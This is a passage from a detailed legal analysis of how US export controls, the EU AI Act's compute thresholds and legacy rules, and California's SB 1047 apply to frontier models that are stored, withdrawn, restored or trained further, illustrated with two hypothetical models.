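The weights control never operated in practice. On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind and replace it. At the same time, it issued three guidance documents, all about advanced chips, which are listed in Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*.

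The announcement did not repeal the regulation, and entry 4E091 stayed on the control list for another 18 months. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine the announcement. GAO concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the AI Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect. It also found that the non-enforcement policy was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress before it could take effect.

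The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking transfers of weights against the rule, because the government has five years to bring a case over an export violation. If Model A's developer had sent a copy to a Brazilian company in January 2026, it would formally have needed a licence, and the government could have brought a case until January 2031. The developer could have argued that it relied on Commerce's own announcement, which seems a strong defence, though no company would want to be the first to test it.

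A new rule formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including entry 4E091, on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It took effect immediately, with public comments open until 19 January 2027. The parts of the old rule that it kept concern chips.

The new controls do not replace the control on weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that they aim to control remote access to chips and servers. The main new requirement is a licence to supply advanced chips for data centres that provide significant computing power to companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries. According to Morrison Foerster, the requirement applies above a set amount of processing power, equivalent to about 760 H100 chips,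 which is far more than one copy of Model A needs.

When Model A returns to service in March 2027, its developer will therefore be able to move the weights to an archive in Norway or Brazil without a licence under 4E091, unless the government introduces a new control before then. Older export restrictions on military uses, sanctioned buyers and embargoed countries could still block some transfers, but they do not depend on the model's training compute.

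## The EU AI Act: old, withdrawn and unreleased models

The EU AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, lower than the US rules, and its duties apply when a model is released in the EU. A model that has never left storage can therefore be far above the threshold without its developer having any duties under the Act. A model that was released, withdrawn and then brought back by its developer is harder to classify, because the Act has no provision on restoring a model.

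### The presumption above 10^25 FLOP

The Act regulates "general-purpose AI models", which can perform a wide range of tasks, and has stricter duties for those with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model is in the stricter class in either of two cases:

- It has high-impact capabilities, meaning "capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models".
- The European Commission, which enforces this part of the Act, decides that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to that.

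The compute threshold belongs to the first case. Under Article 51(2), a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. Model A's training used ten times that amount, and Model B's first round alone used six times. In the second case, the Commission can designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts.

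A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue in the notification that the model is not among the most advanced. This argument may be strong for old models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that the standard should change as models improve, rather than stay at a fixed level of capability. A leading model from 2024 could be well behind the most advanced models by 2027, even though its training compute still triggers the presumption. But the provider has to supply the evidence, the Commission will consider how far the model exceeds the threshold, and the stricter duties apply while the Commission decides.

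Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Some open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty, but not those with systemic risk. The provider of a model with systemic risk must also test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

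### Why the duties depend on a release

The AI Act follows EU product law, which generally applies to goods when a company supplies them rather than when it makes them. Article 2 covers providers "placing on the market general-purpose AI models in the Union", and under Article 3(3) a developer becomes a provider only when it places a model on the market.

Article 3(9) defines placing on the market as "the first making available" of a model on the EU market. Article 3(10) defines making available as supplying the model for distribution or use in that market as a commercial activity, whether paid or free. Both definitions appear unchanged in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the current Act.

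The European Commission gives nine examples in its guidelines. In eight of them, a developer makes a model available in the EU for the first time by one of these routes:

- a software library or package
- an API
- a public site for downloads
- a physical copy
- a cloud service
- a copy on a customer's own machines
- a chatbot on the web
- a mobile app.

The ninth example is internal use of certain kinds, and it is the only one without the words "first time".

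A release outside the EU does not normally count. It can count if another company builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU, unless the developer has clearly ruled out use of the model there. The results below assume that Model A's January 2025 release included the EU.

### Models released before 2 August 2025 and still offered

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. Under Article 111(3), providers of models that "have been placed on the market before 2 August 2025" must take the steps needed to comply by 2 August 2027. Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) calls this provision the "GPAI legacy clause".

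The clause postpones the duties but does not remove them. A provider that still offers an old model in August 2027 will need the same documents, tests and security as the provider of a new one, with one concession. According to the European Commission's guidelines, providers of legacy models do not have to retrain a model, or make it unlearn material, in three circumstances:

- It is not possible to do this for actions already taken.
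- Some of the information about the training data is unavailable.
- Recovering that information would be a disproportionate burden.

The provider must use its copyright policy and its summary of training content to disclose and justify any such gap. The concession does not cover risk assessment, incident reports or cybersecurity, so the provider of a legacy model above 10^25 FLOP must meet the requirements for all three by the deadline.

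Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the duties by demanding information, evaluating models itself, requiring providers to reduce risks or recall a model, and imposing fines. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The duties had already applied for a year to models released after 2 August 2025, but providers of legacy models have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

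### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It took effect on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It mainly delayed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or education, until December 2027 or August 2028. Osborne Clarke's copy has no change to Article 111(3), so the deadline for legacy models is still 2 August 2027.

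Two of the other changes are relevant to stored models. The first concerns Article 111(2), which exempts high-risk systems already on the market until their design changes significantly. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that the exemption now depends on when the provider lawfully supplied the first unit of a given type and model. Later units of the same design are exempt too. The Omnibus's explanation of this rule refers only to Article 111(2) and does not mention general-purpose models.

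The second is a new deadline for marking AI-generated content under Article 50(2). Providers of generative systems released before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The duty applies to the system, such as a chatbot, and has no compute threshold.

### Does restoring a withdrawn model count as a first release?

The Act does not specify how to treat a model that was on the market before 2 August 2025, left it and later returned. It defines "withdrawal" and "recall" only for AI systems, and neither definition affects the date of first release.

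If restoring the model is a new first release, the model loses its legacy status and the provider must comply from the day the model returns. Otherwise, the model keeps that status and the provider has until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The Act's wording favours the provider. Article 3(9) refers to the "first" making available, and a model that was on sale in the EU in 2025 cannot become available there for the first time in 2027. In its questions and answers on the guidelines, the European Commission likewise describes placing on the market as "the first availability on the Union market". Article 111(3) covers models that "have been placed" on the market before the cut-off, which remains true of a model after its withdrawal, and does not require the provider to have offered the model continuously.

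There is more support in the European Commission's *Blue Guide* (2022), its general guidance on EU product law. The Commission's AI guidelines refer to this guide for the meaning of "placing on the market". Three of its rules are relevant:

- **One placing:** a company can place each individual product on the EU market only once.
- **Renting:** renting out the same product again is not a new placing, and the product has to comply with the law as of the first rental.
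- **Repair:** a repaired product does not normally need a new assessment, even if the law changed after its first sale or the owner sent it abroad for the repair.

Selling API access is more like renting out a model than selling it, because customers use the model without receiving the file. The repair rule also suggests that storing an old model should not make it a new one, because storage does not change the file.

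The best opposing argument comes from the same guide, in which the European Commission applies "placing on the market" to each individual product, not to a type of product. If a manufacturer sold a printer before new rules took effect, any printers of the same design that it supplies later must still meet those rules. By analogy, Model A is the design, and each copy that its developer loads onto a server in March 2027 is a new unit. The Digital Omnibus gives this argument some support, because legislators thought it necessary to clarify that the first unit's date is decisive for high-risk systems but did not do the same for general-purpose models.

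But this argument would also remove the protection from models that never left the market. Providers routinely start new copies of a model as demand changes. If each copy were a separate product, every copy started after 2 August 2025 would be outside Article 111(3), and the clause would protect almost nobody. The Commission's examples also concern when a model first becomes available, not when each copy does.

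Another argument for treating restoration as a new release is that weights do not wear out. Old printers break and leave the market, but a developer can bring back an old model many years later. This would be a serious problem if legacy status lasted indefinitely, as it can for high-risk systems. For general-purpose models, that status ends on 2 August 2027, so a provider gains less than two years.

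A changed product could be treated differently. Under the Blue Guide, a product already in use becomes a new product if three conditions are met: a change that the original risk assessment did not foresee alters its performance, purpose or type; the hazard is different or the risk is higher; and someone supplies it again. Noerr's *EU's new Blue Guide* notes that the product must then comply with the law in force when it is released again. An unchanged model does not meet the first condition. The same weights with weaker safeguards, or with new tools for running code, might meet all three, although the Commission's AI guidelines take a broad view of what counts as the same model when its own provider develops it further.

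It would also be difficult to decide how long a model must be absent before its return counts as a new release, because the Act sets no minimum gap, even for a full withdrawal. GPT-4o was briefly absent from ChatGPT a few days after the EU duties began, and it would be odd if OpenAI had lost two years of preparation time as a result. GPT-4o is a weak example of withdrawal, though, because it stayed available through the API.

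Restoring an unchanged model is probably not a first release. This is uncertain because neither the guidelines nor the Blue Guide is binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Noerr criticises the Commission for sometimes using the Blue Guide to expand legal definitions beyond the legislation. A court might therefore give little weight to the comparisons with rental and repair, but it would still have to interpret the word "first", which is in the Act itself.

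### If a withdrawn model stays in storage

Article 111(3) has no exception for a model that is no longer on sale. If Model A were still in storage on 2 August 2027, its developer would be the provider of a model that "has been placed" on the market before the cut-off. On a literal reading, the developer would have to comply.

The opposite view is that the duties apply only while a model is being developed, made available or used, and a stored file is in none of these stages. The Commission's guidelines do not define when a model's lifecycle ends. Testing a model that nobody can use would achieve little, and the Commission would probably have more urgent cases.

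Security is the exception, because the European Commission regards the theft of a model's parameters as a serious incident that providers of systemic-risk models must report. If the duties continue during storage, the provider would have to report the theft of Model A from an archive. A cautious developer would complete the documents by the deadline and keep the file secure, which it has reason to do regardless of the Act.

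### Models trained before August 2025 and first released later

Article 111(3) gives legacy status only to models that were on the market before 2 August 2025. The date of training does not matter, so a model that was finished but unreleased on 2 August 2025 counts as a new model when it comes out.

Ordinary product law leads to the same result. Under the European Commission's Blue Guide, goods in a manufacturer's own stock are not yet on the market. Goods that the manufacturer has not supplied by the end of a transition period must meet the new rules in full, even if they were made years earlier.

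In its AI guidelines, the Commission expected developers that had already trained a systemic-risk model, and planned to release it after 2 August 2025, to notify it by 16 August. Those expecting difficulty with the other duties were to tell the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises AI models, how and when they would comply. The Commission promised particular consideration for companies with no earlier systemic-risk model on the market.

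That flexibility was mainly for the first year. The European Commission says in its questions and answers that it will enforce full compliance, including through fines, from 2 August 2026. The concession on retraining and missing data applies only to legacy models, so a developer that stores an unreleased model will need to keep its training records for the documentation and the public summary.

### Models kept for internal use or research

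If a developer stores a model and never uses or supplies it, the duties do not apply, because it has not placed anything on the market. Two provisions cover research:

- **Article 2(6)** excludes models that a developer created and uses solely for scientific research and development.
- **Article 2(8)** excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions.

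A commercial model awaiting release does not fit Article 2(6), because its developer did not build it only for research, but it does fit Article 2(8). Article 2(8) would cover laboratory work on Model B while it is unreleased, but not the same work on Model A after its withdrawal, because Model A has already been on the market. No provision restores the exclusion when a developer takes a model off sale.

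Internal business use is less clear. The European Commission treats a model as being on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. If Model B's developer used the unreleased model to screen job applicants in Paris, the second condition would probably apply. Using it to tidy internal meeting notes would probably meet neither condition. Using it to write most of the code for a company's products is harder to classify, because the guidelines do not define "essential".

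It is also doubtful whether the Act supports the Commission's view. Article 3(10) requires someone to supply the model, and a company that uses its own model has not obviously supplied it to anyone. The Act's term "putting into service" includes a company's own use, but it applies only to AI systems. The Blue Guide's general rule is that making a product for one's own use is not placing it on the market, but Cooley's *The new blue EU updates key Blue Guide to products laws* (2022) points out that one of the Guide's examples suggests the opposite when a manufacturer supplies products to its own employees.

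Recital 97, part of the Act's introductory text, partly supports the Commission. It exempts purely internal processes only if they are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights, but adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. Even minor internal use of a model above 10^25 FLOP could therefore be covered. However, a recital only helps to interpret the articles and cannot create a duty by itself, and the articles still require a release.

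### Model A and Model B in 2027

Model A returns to the EU market in March 2027, four to five months before the legacy deadline. The table compares it with Model B as if the developer had released Model B that same month without the second round of training.

| Model and history | Deciding text | When the full duties apply |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, on sale in the EU in 2025 and restored unchanged | Article 111(3), if restoring is not a first release | 2 August 2027 |
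| Model A, if a court decides that restoring is a first release | Article 3(9) | March 2027 |
| Model A, if its 2025 release had excluded the EU | Article 3(9) | March 2027 |
| Model B in its original form, first released in March 2027 | Article 3(9) | March 2027, with notification before release |

On the more likely reading, Model A's developer can restore the model in March and finish its compliance work by August. To avoid the legal risk, the developer could do the work before restoring the model, which would mean starting a few months early. If it restored the model after 2 August 2027, the full duties would apply on either reading.

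Model B gets no extra time, although its 6×10^25 FLOP is well below Model A's total. Its developer must notify the Commission, and the two-week period may have started long before 2027. If the first round of training was complete by 2 August 2025 and the developer already planned a release, the Commission expected a notification by 16 August 2025. If the developer had no such plan, the deadline is most likely two weeks after it decides to release the model, but neither the Act nor the guidelines address that case.

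Both developers could argue in their notifications that models trained in 2024 and 2025 are no longer among the most advanced. Model B's developer would have the easier case, because that model exceeds the threshold by less. If the Commission agreed, the systemic-risk duties would end when it informed the developer, but the basic duties on documentation, copyright and training content would remain.

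A chatbot built on Model A would have to mark its output as AI-generated from the day it returns in March, regardless of how the question about first release is settled. The deadline for marking such content passed on 2 December 2026, while the model was in storage.

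## The EU counting rules when a stored model is trained further

A model that has spent a year or two in storage is out of date, so its owner may want to train it further before offering it again. Under the AI Act, the new training adds to the model's compute total. It may also turn the old model into a new one for legal purposes, which can make the duties apply sooner or shift them to another company. The outcome depends mainly on who does the training.

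Model A and Model B are both far above the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP before any further training, so more training does not change their class. Further training can change the class of a smaller stored model. For example, a further 3×10^24 FLOP would bring a model trained with 8×10^24 FLOP to 1.1×10^25, which is above the threshold.

### What counts toward the total

Article 51(2) refers to the "cumulative amount of computation" used for training. Recital 111 explains that this covers methods "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", and gives pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples. In the annex to its guidelines, the European Commission asks providers to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The annex then deals with particular cases:

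| Compute spent on | Counted? |
|---|---|
| Any training that directly updates the model's parameters | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is not public, including data the developer discards | Yes |
| Training earlier weights that the developer merges or builds on | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | No |
| Research and failed experiments that only teach the developer's staff something | No |
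| Training helper models, such as a reward model that scores answers | No |
| Training the parent model used in distillation | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

The annex has no exception for a gap between rounds of training, so Model B's total is 1.1×10^26 FLOP when it is released in 2027.

Generating data that is later discarded can add a lot to the compute count. Suppose Model B's developer also has a copy of Model A and uses it to generate 2 trillion tokens for Model B's second round of training. At 2 operations per parameter per token, this adds 4×10^24 FLOP. If the developer instead generates 20 trillion tokens and keeps the best tenth, this adds 4×10^25 FLOP, almost as much as the second round itself. The compute used to generate the data doesn't count if the data is publicly accessible.

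Read strictly, the words "prior to deployment" in Recital 111 would end the count at a model's first release, so any training that Model A received after January 2025 would not count. The Commission evidently reads them more broadly, because in its guidelines it tells providers below the threshold to monitor their compute throughout the model's lifecycle, which continues after release. The strict reading would also let a developer release a model early and do much of the training afterwards without it counting. Model B is unaffected because both of its training rounds come before its first release.

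### Merged models and models built from earlier weights

If a developer merges several models, or starts a new one from existing weights, the compute used to produce those weights counts too. A developer therefore cannot restart the count by loading Model B's stored weights and calling the result a new model. Merging two stored models of 6×10^24 FLOP each gives a total of 1.2×10^25 FLOP, which exceeds the threshold even though neither model does alone.

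The annex does not specify how to count compute when the merged models share an ancestor. Suppose a developer makes two fine-tuned versions of Model A, using 10^24 FLOP for each, and merges them. The total is 1.04×10^26 if Model A's original training counts once and 2.06×10^26 if it counts twice. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends counting a shared base once. That seems right, because the developer trained it only once.

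The study is more lenient than the Commission about models assembled from existing weights. If a developer combines ten models of 10^25 FLOP each into one mixture-of-experts model, the Commission's annex counts the compute of all ten, or 10^26 FLOP, while Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest component, or 10^25 FLOP. They argue that such a model mostly reuses abilities its parts already had, but they concede that a developer could hide compute this way.

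### Further training by the same provider

According to the European Commission's guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its "large pre-training run", the foundational run that builds its general capabilities. Any later development by the provider or on its behalf, before or after release, belongs to the same model. In earlier answers to questions, the Commission also took the view that different stages of development do not make different models.

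A provider that trains a restored model further therefore has to update its existing documents and continue its risk assessment, but does not have to start again as if the model were new. If the provider trains on additional data, it also has to update the public summary of training content. Clifford Chance's *Is the AI Act any clearer with respect to GPAI models?* (2025) gives the schedule for these updates as every six months, or sooner if the change is significant.

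For the stored model of 8×10^24 FLOP, the two-week notification period starts when the provider learns that further training will take the total over the threshold, which can be before training is complete. Erben and colleagues suggest that the provider notify when it commits its computing resources, which they say happens between a few days and two weeks before a typical run begins.

The lifecycle rule does not specify when later training becomes a new large pre-training run. Model B's second round is large enough that it could be classified either way. It looks much like a foundational run if it uses a broad new collection of text, but like post-training if it consists of reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. The classification could matter for a legacy model, but it makes little difference to Model B, because in both cases the stored weights' 6×10^25 FLOP is counted and the first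 release is in 2027.

### Does a legacy model keep the 2027 deadline?

Suppose Model A's developer trains the model for a further 4×10^25 FLOP before restoring it, bringing the total to 1.42×10^26 FLOP. The duties apply from 2 August 2027 if this is still the model that the developer released in January 2025, or from its release in March if it is a new model.

The Commission has answered most of this question in its guidelines, which apply the August 2027 deadline to legacy models "throughout their entire lifecycle". The lifecycle includes later development by the provider, so on that reading Model A keeps the deadline.

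Clifford Chance reaches a similar conclusion more cautiously. It calls the Commission's answers partial and says only that the lifecycle rule gives some support to the provider's argument. It also makes an exception for a large new pre-training run, which it says would create a new model. It reports that earlier working documents set a limit of one third of the original compute for the original provider too. Model A's extra training used 39 percent of its original compute, so it would have become a new model under those documents.

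The AI Office has since published another set of answers. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that they cover models modified by another company, but does not mention providers that train their own legacy models further.

There is a reasonable case against the Commission's reading. Recital 97 says that developers can modify or fine-tune models "into new models", and the Blue Guide says that important changes can make a product new. As quoted in the guidelines, neither text is limited to changes by another company. A court could decide that a heavily retrained model is new no matter who trained it, and Model A's developer would then lose about five months. The developer could also lose those months if a court treated restoration itself as a first release, so further training adds a second legal risk.

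### Further training by another company

The rules are different when another company does the training without acting for the original provider. The Commission calls such a company a downstream modifier. It becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines treat a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indicator of such a change.

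A third of Model A's compute is 3.4×10^25 FLOP, and a third of Model B's first round is 2×10^25. The results for several possible modifications are:

| Stored model | Further training | Share of original | If the original provider does it | If another company does it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10^24 | 1% | Same model, 2027 deadline | Not a provider |
| Model A | 4×10^25 | 39% | Same model, probably 2027 deadline | Becomes a provider |
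| Model B | 10^25 | 17% | Same model, duties from first release | Not a provider |
| Model B | 5×10^25 | 83% | Same model, duties from first release | Becomes a provider |

A company that becomes a provider by modifying a model has to document only the modification and the new training data. But if the original was a model with systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model is one too. The company must then notify the Commission and carry out the systemic-risk duties. It probably does not get the extra time allowed for legacy models. Clifford Chance concludes that the rules seem to apply from 2 August 2025 to any third party that significantly changes a legacy model.

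It can be unclear who is modifying the model. If a customer fine-tunes Model A through the original provider's API, the provider still controls the weights. Under the guidelines, control of the weights may be an important factor, so the Commission might treat the fine-tuning as the provider's own development.

The guidelines also leave open whether the compute from separate rounds of training is added together. A company could train Model A further in three rounds of 1.5×10^25 FLOP each. Each round is below the limit of 3.4×10^25, but the total of 4.5×10^25 is above it. Since the Commission counts compute cumulatively for models with systemic risk, it would probably add the rounds together if one company did them all. It is much less clear whether it would do so if three companies each did one round.

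A further gap affects models just below the systemic-risk threshold. If the provider of the stored 8×10^24 FLOP model trains it with another 2.5×10^24, the total is 1.05×10^25 and the provider must notify the Commission. If another company adds the same amount, it has used less than a third of the original compute and is not a provider under the indicator, although the model is now above 10^25. The same can happen with any original model between 7.5×10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues suggest a change that would close this gap, which is to base notification on the combined compute of the original training and the enhancement when different companies carry them out.

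### When the modifier does not know the original compute

A company that buys an old model may not know how much compute went into it. If it cannot estimate the figure either, the guidelines replace the one-third limit with a fixed one:

- If the original is a model with systemic risk, the limit is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3×10^24 FLOP.
- For any other general-purpose model, the limit is a third of 10^23, or about 3.3×10^22 FLOP. (The Commission uses 10^23 as its indicator of whether a model is general-purpose at all.)

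For Model A, the fixed limit is about a tenth of the ordinary one. A company that uses 5×10^24 FLOP to train the model further therefore becomes a provider only if it does not know Model A's original training compute and cannot estimate it.

The difference is much greater for the stored model of 8×10^24 FLOP, which is not presumed to have systemic risk. Its ordinary limit is about 2.7×10^24 FLOP, roughly 80 times the fixed limit. Fine-tuning with 1 percent of the original compute would use 8×10^22 FLOP, enough to make the buyer a provider if the records are missing. A seller can prevent this problem for its buyers by keeping good records.

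### Estimating and checking an old model's compute

The original provider also needs the training-compute figure, because Annex XI of the Act requires it in the technical documentation. The Commission's concession on missing information for legacy models covers training data, not compute. However, providers may estimate compute by any method, as long as they judge the result accurate within 30 percent and document their assumptions.

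The guidelines describe two methods. One is the formula based on parameters and tokens, which gave 1.02×10^26 FLOP for Model A. The other is based on hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

In this formula, N is the number of chips, L the training time in seconds, H each chip's maximum speed, and U the average share of that speed the chips achieved. For Model A, 20,000 H100 chips running for five months at 40 percent of their maximum speed would give about the same total.

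Suppose the developer has lost the token count and the performance logs, and has only invoices showing 72 million chip-hours. Erben and colleagues report that language-model training usually runs at 20 to 60 percent of the chips' maximum speed, so the total could be between 5.1×10^25 and 1.5×10^26 FLOP. Even the lowest figure is five times the EU threshold, so Model A's class is clear. But the range is wider than the 30 percent margin allows, and it puts the one-third limit between 1.7×10^25 and 5.1×10^25 FLOP.

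A developer can prevent this by storing a short record with the weights. The documentation that Erben and colleagues recommend would include:

- the number and type of chips in each phase of training, and how long each phase took
- the share of maximum speed the chips achieved
- the number of parameters, including how many the model uses on each token
- the number of training tokens
- the estimation method and its assumptions.

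They consider averages acceptable, because logs for every chip would be unwieldy on a very large cluster. They would also require providers to report both estimates and use the geometric mean. In their sample of 23 models, the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They would treat a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance.

Checking the figure from outside is harder. Erben and colleagues suggest asking cloud companies for data on the chips a developer used, but about three quarters of data centres are outside Europe, and a cloud company may not have kept records of an old run. A regulator could also estimate the compute from a model's test results. For a stored model, that estimate would have to assume the methods in use when the model was trained. At the rate of progress assumed earlier, a regulator that judged Model A by the methods of March 2027 would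 estimate 1.3×10^25 FLOP, an eighth of the true figure.

### Raising or lowering the threshold

The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold without a new law. Erben and colleagues recommend raising it to 10^26 and reviewing it twice a year. They argue that the current figure captures too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk.

With a threshold of 10^26, Model A would still be above it, but by only 2 percent, well within the permitted margin of error. Model B would be below the threshold while in storage and would cross it during the second round of training. Whether the Act presumes that Model B has systemic risk would then depend on how the EU counts further training.

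Better training methods are an argument for lowering the threshold instead. Erben and colleagues consider this a last resort. A lower threshold would also capture many old models, and they suggest that excluding those might require a cut-off based on the date of development.

### Small modifications with large effects

The main objection to the one-third rule is that a modification can make a model much more capable with far less compute. A company that trains a new model from scratch with 2×10^25 FLOP must meet the systemic-risk duties unless it persuades the Commission otherwise. A company that puts 3×10^25 FLOP into Model A is not a provider under the indicator, even though it used more compute and started from a stronger base.

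Erben and colleagues cite a small model whose score on a test of school mathematics rose from 45 to 68 percent after extra training that used about 2 percent of its original compute. They also cite DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model whose developer used about 20 percent of the total compute on post-training. That is a quarter of what it used on pre-training, so another company could have done the same work on the base model without reaching the one-third limit. The first result concerns a single narrow skill, and Erben and colleagues warn that R1 may not be typical. They still say that compute thresholds would stop working if companies kept reusing old base models and improving them with little compute. In 2025 they saw no sign of this.

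The Commission chose this rule because it expects a modification of this size to change a model significantly and involve a lot of new data, which makes new documentation worthwhile. It set the limit as a proportion rather than a fixed amount because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. It accepts that few modifications currently reach the limit and says it may change its approach. The Commission's *General FAQ* adds that the high limit lets most developers build on existing models without an excessive burden.

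These are good reasons to exempt ordinary fine-tuning, but they do not show that modifications below the limit are safe. Under the guidelines, the one-third rule is only an indicator, and the underlying test is whether the model has changed significantly. In principle, the Commission could apply that test to a small modification with large effects. But the FAQ presents the one-third limit as the point at which a company becomes a provider, so a company below it could reasonably believe that it had no duties.

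One alternative is to test how the modified model behaves. Another study in the Joint Research Centre's series, *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models*, takes this approach. Testing would suit stored models because a company can run the same tests on the old and new versions. But the company would not know whether it was a provider until it had finished training.

The Commission also argues that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change a model's risks. This implies that the original provider should allow for smaller modifications in its own risk assessment. That may work when the provider is active, but Model A's provider has until August 2027 to complete its assessment, and a provider that has gone out of business will never do one. If another company restored such a model and improved it with 10^25 FLOP of further training,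 perhaps no one would have a duty to assess the result.

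## California: SB 1047 on copies and SB 53 on developers

California's legislature has passed two bills on AI models trained with more than 10^26 operations. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have regulated the models and every copy a developer controlled. SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, regulates the companies that trained such models. Model A exceeds the threshold in both bills, and it had been in storage for less than a month when SB 53 took effect.

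### SB 1047: covered models and their copies

Under the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a model could become a "covered model" in two ways:

- **Training** with more than 10^26 operations, at a cost of more than $100 million.
- **Fine-tuning** of an existing covered model with at least 3×10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million.

The developer would have calculated the cost from average cloud prices when the training or fine-tuning began, so a later fall in chip rental prices would not have changed it. At an estimated 72 million chip-hours, Model A costs more than $100 million at any price above about $1.39 an hour. Heim and Koessler called $1.80 rather optimistic in 2024, so Model A would almost certainly have been a covered model.

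The bill also defined a "covered model derivative", which could be any of these:

- an unmodified copy of a covered model
- a copy changed after training by some means other than fine-tuning, such as removing its safeguards
- a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3×10^25 operations
- a copy combined with other software.

The bill listed unmodified copies because of a loophole in an earlier draft, which exempted derivatives from most duties. In *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a hearing that June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out that a developer could train a model, copy it to different hardware and claim the exemption for the copy. The committee's amendments made developers responsible for both covered models and derivatives.

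SB 1047 would have settled whether each copy of an old model counts as a new product, a question that EU law leaves open. When Model A's developer loads the file onto a server in March 2027, it creates an unmodified copy, which would have had the same legal status as the original under the bill. The copy would not have needed its own compliance statement on first use if the developer had already filed one for the original.

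Fine-tuned copies were harder to classify. Under the final text, a fine-tuned copy was the third kind of derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which would buy about 5×10^24 operations at the chip price and speed assumed earlier. Under a literal reading, a copy of Model A fine-tuned with 10^24 operations, for about $2 million, was neither a covered model nor a derivative, unless the developer also combined it with other software. The June draft had no minimum cost, so this exclusion was probably a drafting mistake.

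Under SB 1047, the original developer remained responsible for a model until someone else fine-tuned it with nearly a third of the original compute. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection was not sure that any developer could guarantee a model's safety across that range. OpenAI has said that its models' behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 fine-tuning examples, which the committee put at roughly 200,000 tokens. That is one part in 65 million of the 13 trillion tokens that OpenAI used to train GPT-4, according to leaked figures.

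Model B would have been a borderline case. Its second round of training was not "fine-tuning" as the bill defined it, because the stored model was not yet a covered model. The finished model would therefore have been covered only if the 10^26 threshold applied to the combined compute of both rounds. That is the natural reading of "trained using", but the bill did not say whether to add up compute from separate rounds.

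### Duties that a finished model would have escaped

Many of SB 1047's duties applied "before beginning to initially train a covered model". The bill would have taken effect on 1 January 2025, just after Model A's training ended, so these duties could not have applied to Model A. The rest of the bill applied later in a model's life.

| When the duty applied | What the developer had to do | Effect on Model A |
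|---|---|---|
| Before initial training | Set up cybersecurity, a way to shut the model down and a written safety protocol | None |
| Before using or releasing the model | Assess the risk of critical harm, record the tests and add safeguards | Applies in January 2025 and arguably again in March 2027 |
| Every year | Review the safety measures and, from 2026, pay for an outside audit | Applies even in storage |
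| Every year while the model is in use or available | File a signed compliance statement | Stops during storage |
| Within 72 hours of learning of a safety incident | Report it to the state's Attorney General | Applies even in storage |

The bill would also have banned using or releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. This ban would have applied to Model A's return in 2027 whether or not its developer had to repeat the earlier assessment.

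The shutdown duty was one of the duties that did not apply to Model A. A "full shutdown" meant stopping the operation of the model and of all derivatives "controlled by a developer". This excluded copies held by other people, which addressed a complaint from open-source developers. Even for a newer model, a shutdown would not have removed the stored weights, because an archived file is not operating. The June draft would have let a court order a developer to delete a model and its weights. The final text did not mention deletion, but it let a court grant "any other relief that the court deems appropriate", which might have included deletion.

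Model A's developer may not have been covered. The bill defined a developer as a person that "performs" the initial training, and this company had finished training before the bill could take effect. A court would probably have read "performs" as describing the company's role, because otherwise the duties on use and release would end as soon as training did.

### What SB 53 counts, and whom it covers

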